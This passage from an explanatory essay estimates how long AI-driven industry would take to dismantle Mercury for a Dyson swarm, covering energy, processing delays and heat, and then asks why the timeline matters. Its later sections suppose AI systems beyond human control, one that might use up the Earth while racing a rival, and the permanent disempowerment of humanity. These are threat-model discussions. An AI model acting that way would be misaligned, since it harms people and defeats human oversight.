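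Nearly all of the 31 years comes from the five-year delay. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, according to IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm*. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second. If a complete swarm captured a third of that and spent a tenth of the captured power on lifting, it could lift all of Mercury in about 40 hours, and each collector could supply the energy to lift the material for another collector in the same time. The swarm could then double in little more than a day if there were no delay, but with a five-year delay, the formula used earlier for solar panels, *gTe*^(*gL*) = 1, gives one doubling about every eight months.

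The project would take roughly nine years if processing took one year instead of five, and about a century if processing took twenty. The assumed delay therefore affects the project's length far more than the assumed efficiency does. The delay is also untested, since nobody has tried to make solar collectors on Mercury.

Other estimates vary widely. IFLScience also reports one of 174 years for a project that invests less energy at the start. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers 20 to 60 years more likely, based partly on a replication of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. It considers five years too long for processing after AGI, but objects that the model leaves out refining materials and building infrastructure. The infrastructure objection is stronger. The energy left after lifting is about 50 megajoules per kilogram of the planet, which should be plenty for refining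 iron. But building the mines, smelters and launchers also takes energy, and new factories use a large share of the energy in a fast-growing industry.

Heat is another problem. The Quantum Milkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that towards the end, a significant fraction of the Sun's energy would be going into one small planet. If only a tenth of the energy used for lifting turned into heat on Mercury, and the surface had to stay cool enough not to melt, radiating that heat away would take several centuries. The robots could partly avoid this by launching the rock hot, so that it carried heat away, and refining it in space. Even so, 31 years looks too short to dismantle a whole planet unless the launchers waste very little energy.

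But a swarm might not need a whole planet. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong explains that half of Mercury would make a shell about half a millimetre thick at the distance of Mercury's orbit, and that most of the swarm would be simple mirrors. Armstrong considers it conservative to assume that planets would have to be taken apart, and daring to assume that materials would be good enough to make this unnecessary. Collectors as light as Binder's plastic film would need about a fortieth of the material. A swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's light would supply millions of times as much power as the world uses today.

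Machines in space would still need cooling. With no air or water to carry heat away, they could lose it only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu note that large orbiting data centres would need cooling fins covering several square kilometres. At 60°C, a flat panel radiates about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.7 square kilometres of panels. These would take a lot of metal, but far less than the solar collectors.

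### Does it matter whether this takes years or centuries?

Some people expect Dyson swarms within a few years of automated AI research, another forecast that Epoch AI thinks needs more engineering analysis to support it. Human survival rarely depends on whether they are right. An AI that can take a planet apart has probably been beyond human control for some time, and earlier events on Earth will already have left people dead, powerless or safe. The arguments about misalignment and loss of control would be almost unchanged if a Dyson swarm took 500 years.

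The main exception is an AI that cares about people a little and has to choose between using up the Earth and waiting. In an online discussion about boiling the oceans, one participant estimated that boiling them would speed up an AI's expansion into space by a few years at most, and more likely by days. If that is right, a patient AI would lose very little by sparing the Earth, even at the start. An AI racing a rival might not feel able to wait, because if industry doubles every eight months, a two-year delay would leave it with an eighth of its rival's industry.

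Speed matters more to arguments about who gets to use the rest of the universe in the long run. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says about four billion galaxies are within reach. People could survive in comfort on Earth and still lose nearly all of that to AI systems. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today may find this tolerable, while someone who hopes for trillions of future lives may consider it almost as bad as extinction. Calling both this loss and extinction "existential" hides that disagreement.

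Even here, delay would do little harm compared with losing control. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. If all four billion reachable galaxies were lost at an even rate over the next ten billion years, waiting a century to decide what to do would put about 40 of them out of reach. The long-run future is therefore a poor reason to hurry. These figures assume that today's cosmology is correct, and Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, warns that revisions to it could change them dramatically.

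People who kept control might not build a Dyson swarm. In a comment on *On Eating the Sun*, a reader argues that under any vaguely democratic government, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, so humanity would probably leave the Sun alone. The post predicts that people will eventually dismantle the Sun even if they stay in charge. But a majority that wanted to keep the Earth could allow mining on Mercury and still insist on a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through, which would lose too little energy for anyone to notice.

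Humanity would have to settle the rules for dividing resources in space early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of these resources among the problems that need new laws and institutions. No country has factories in space yet, so each would give up little by agreeing to a fair division. Once one country or company had a self-copying mine on Mercury, it would have much more to lose by sharing.
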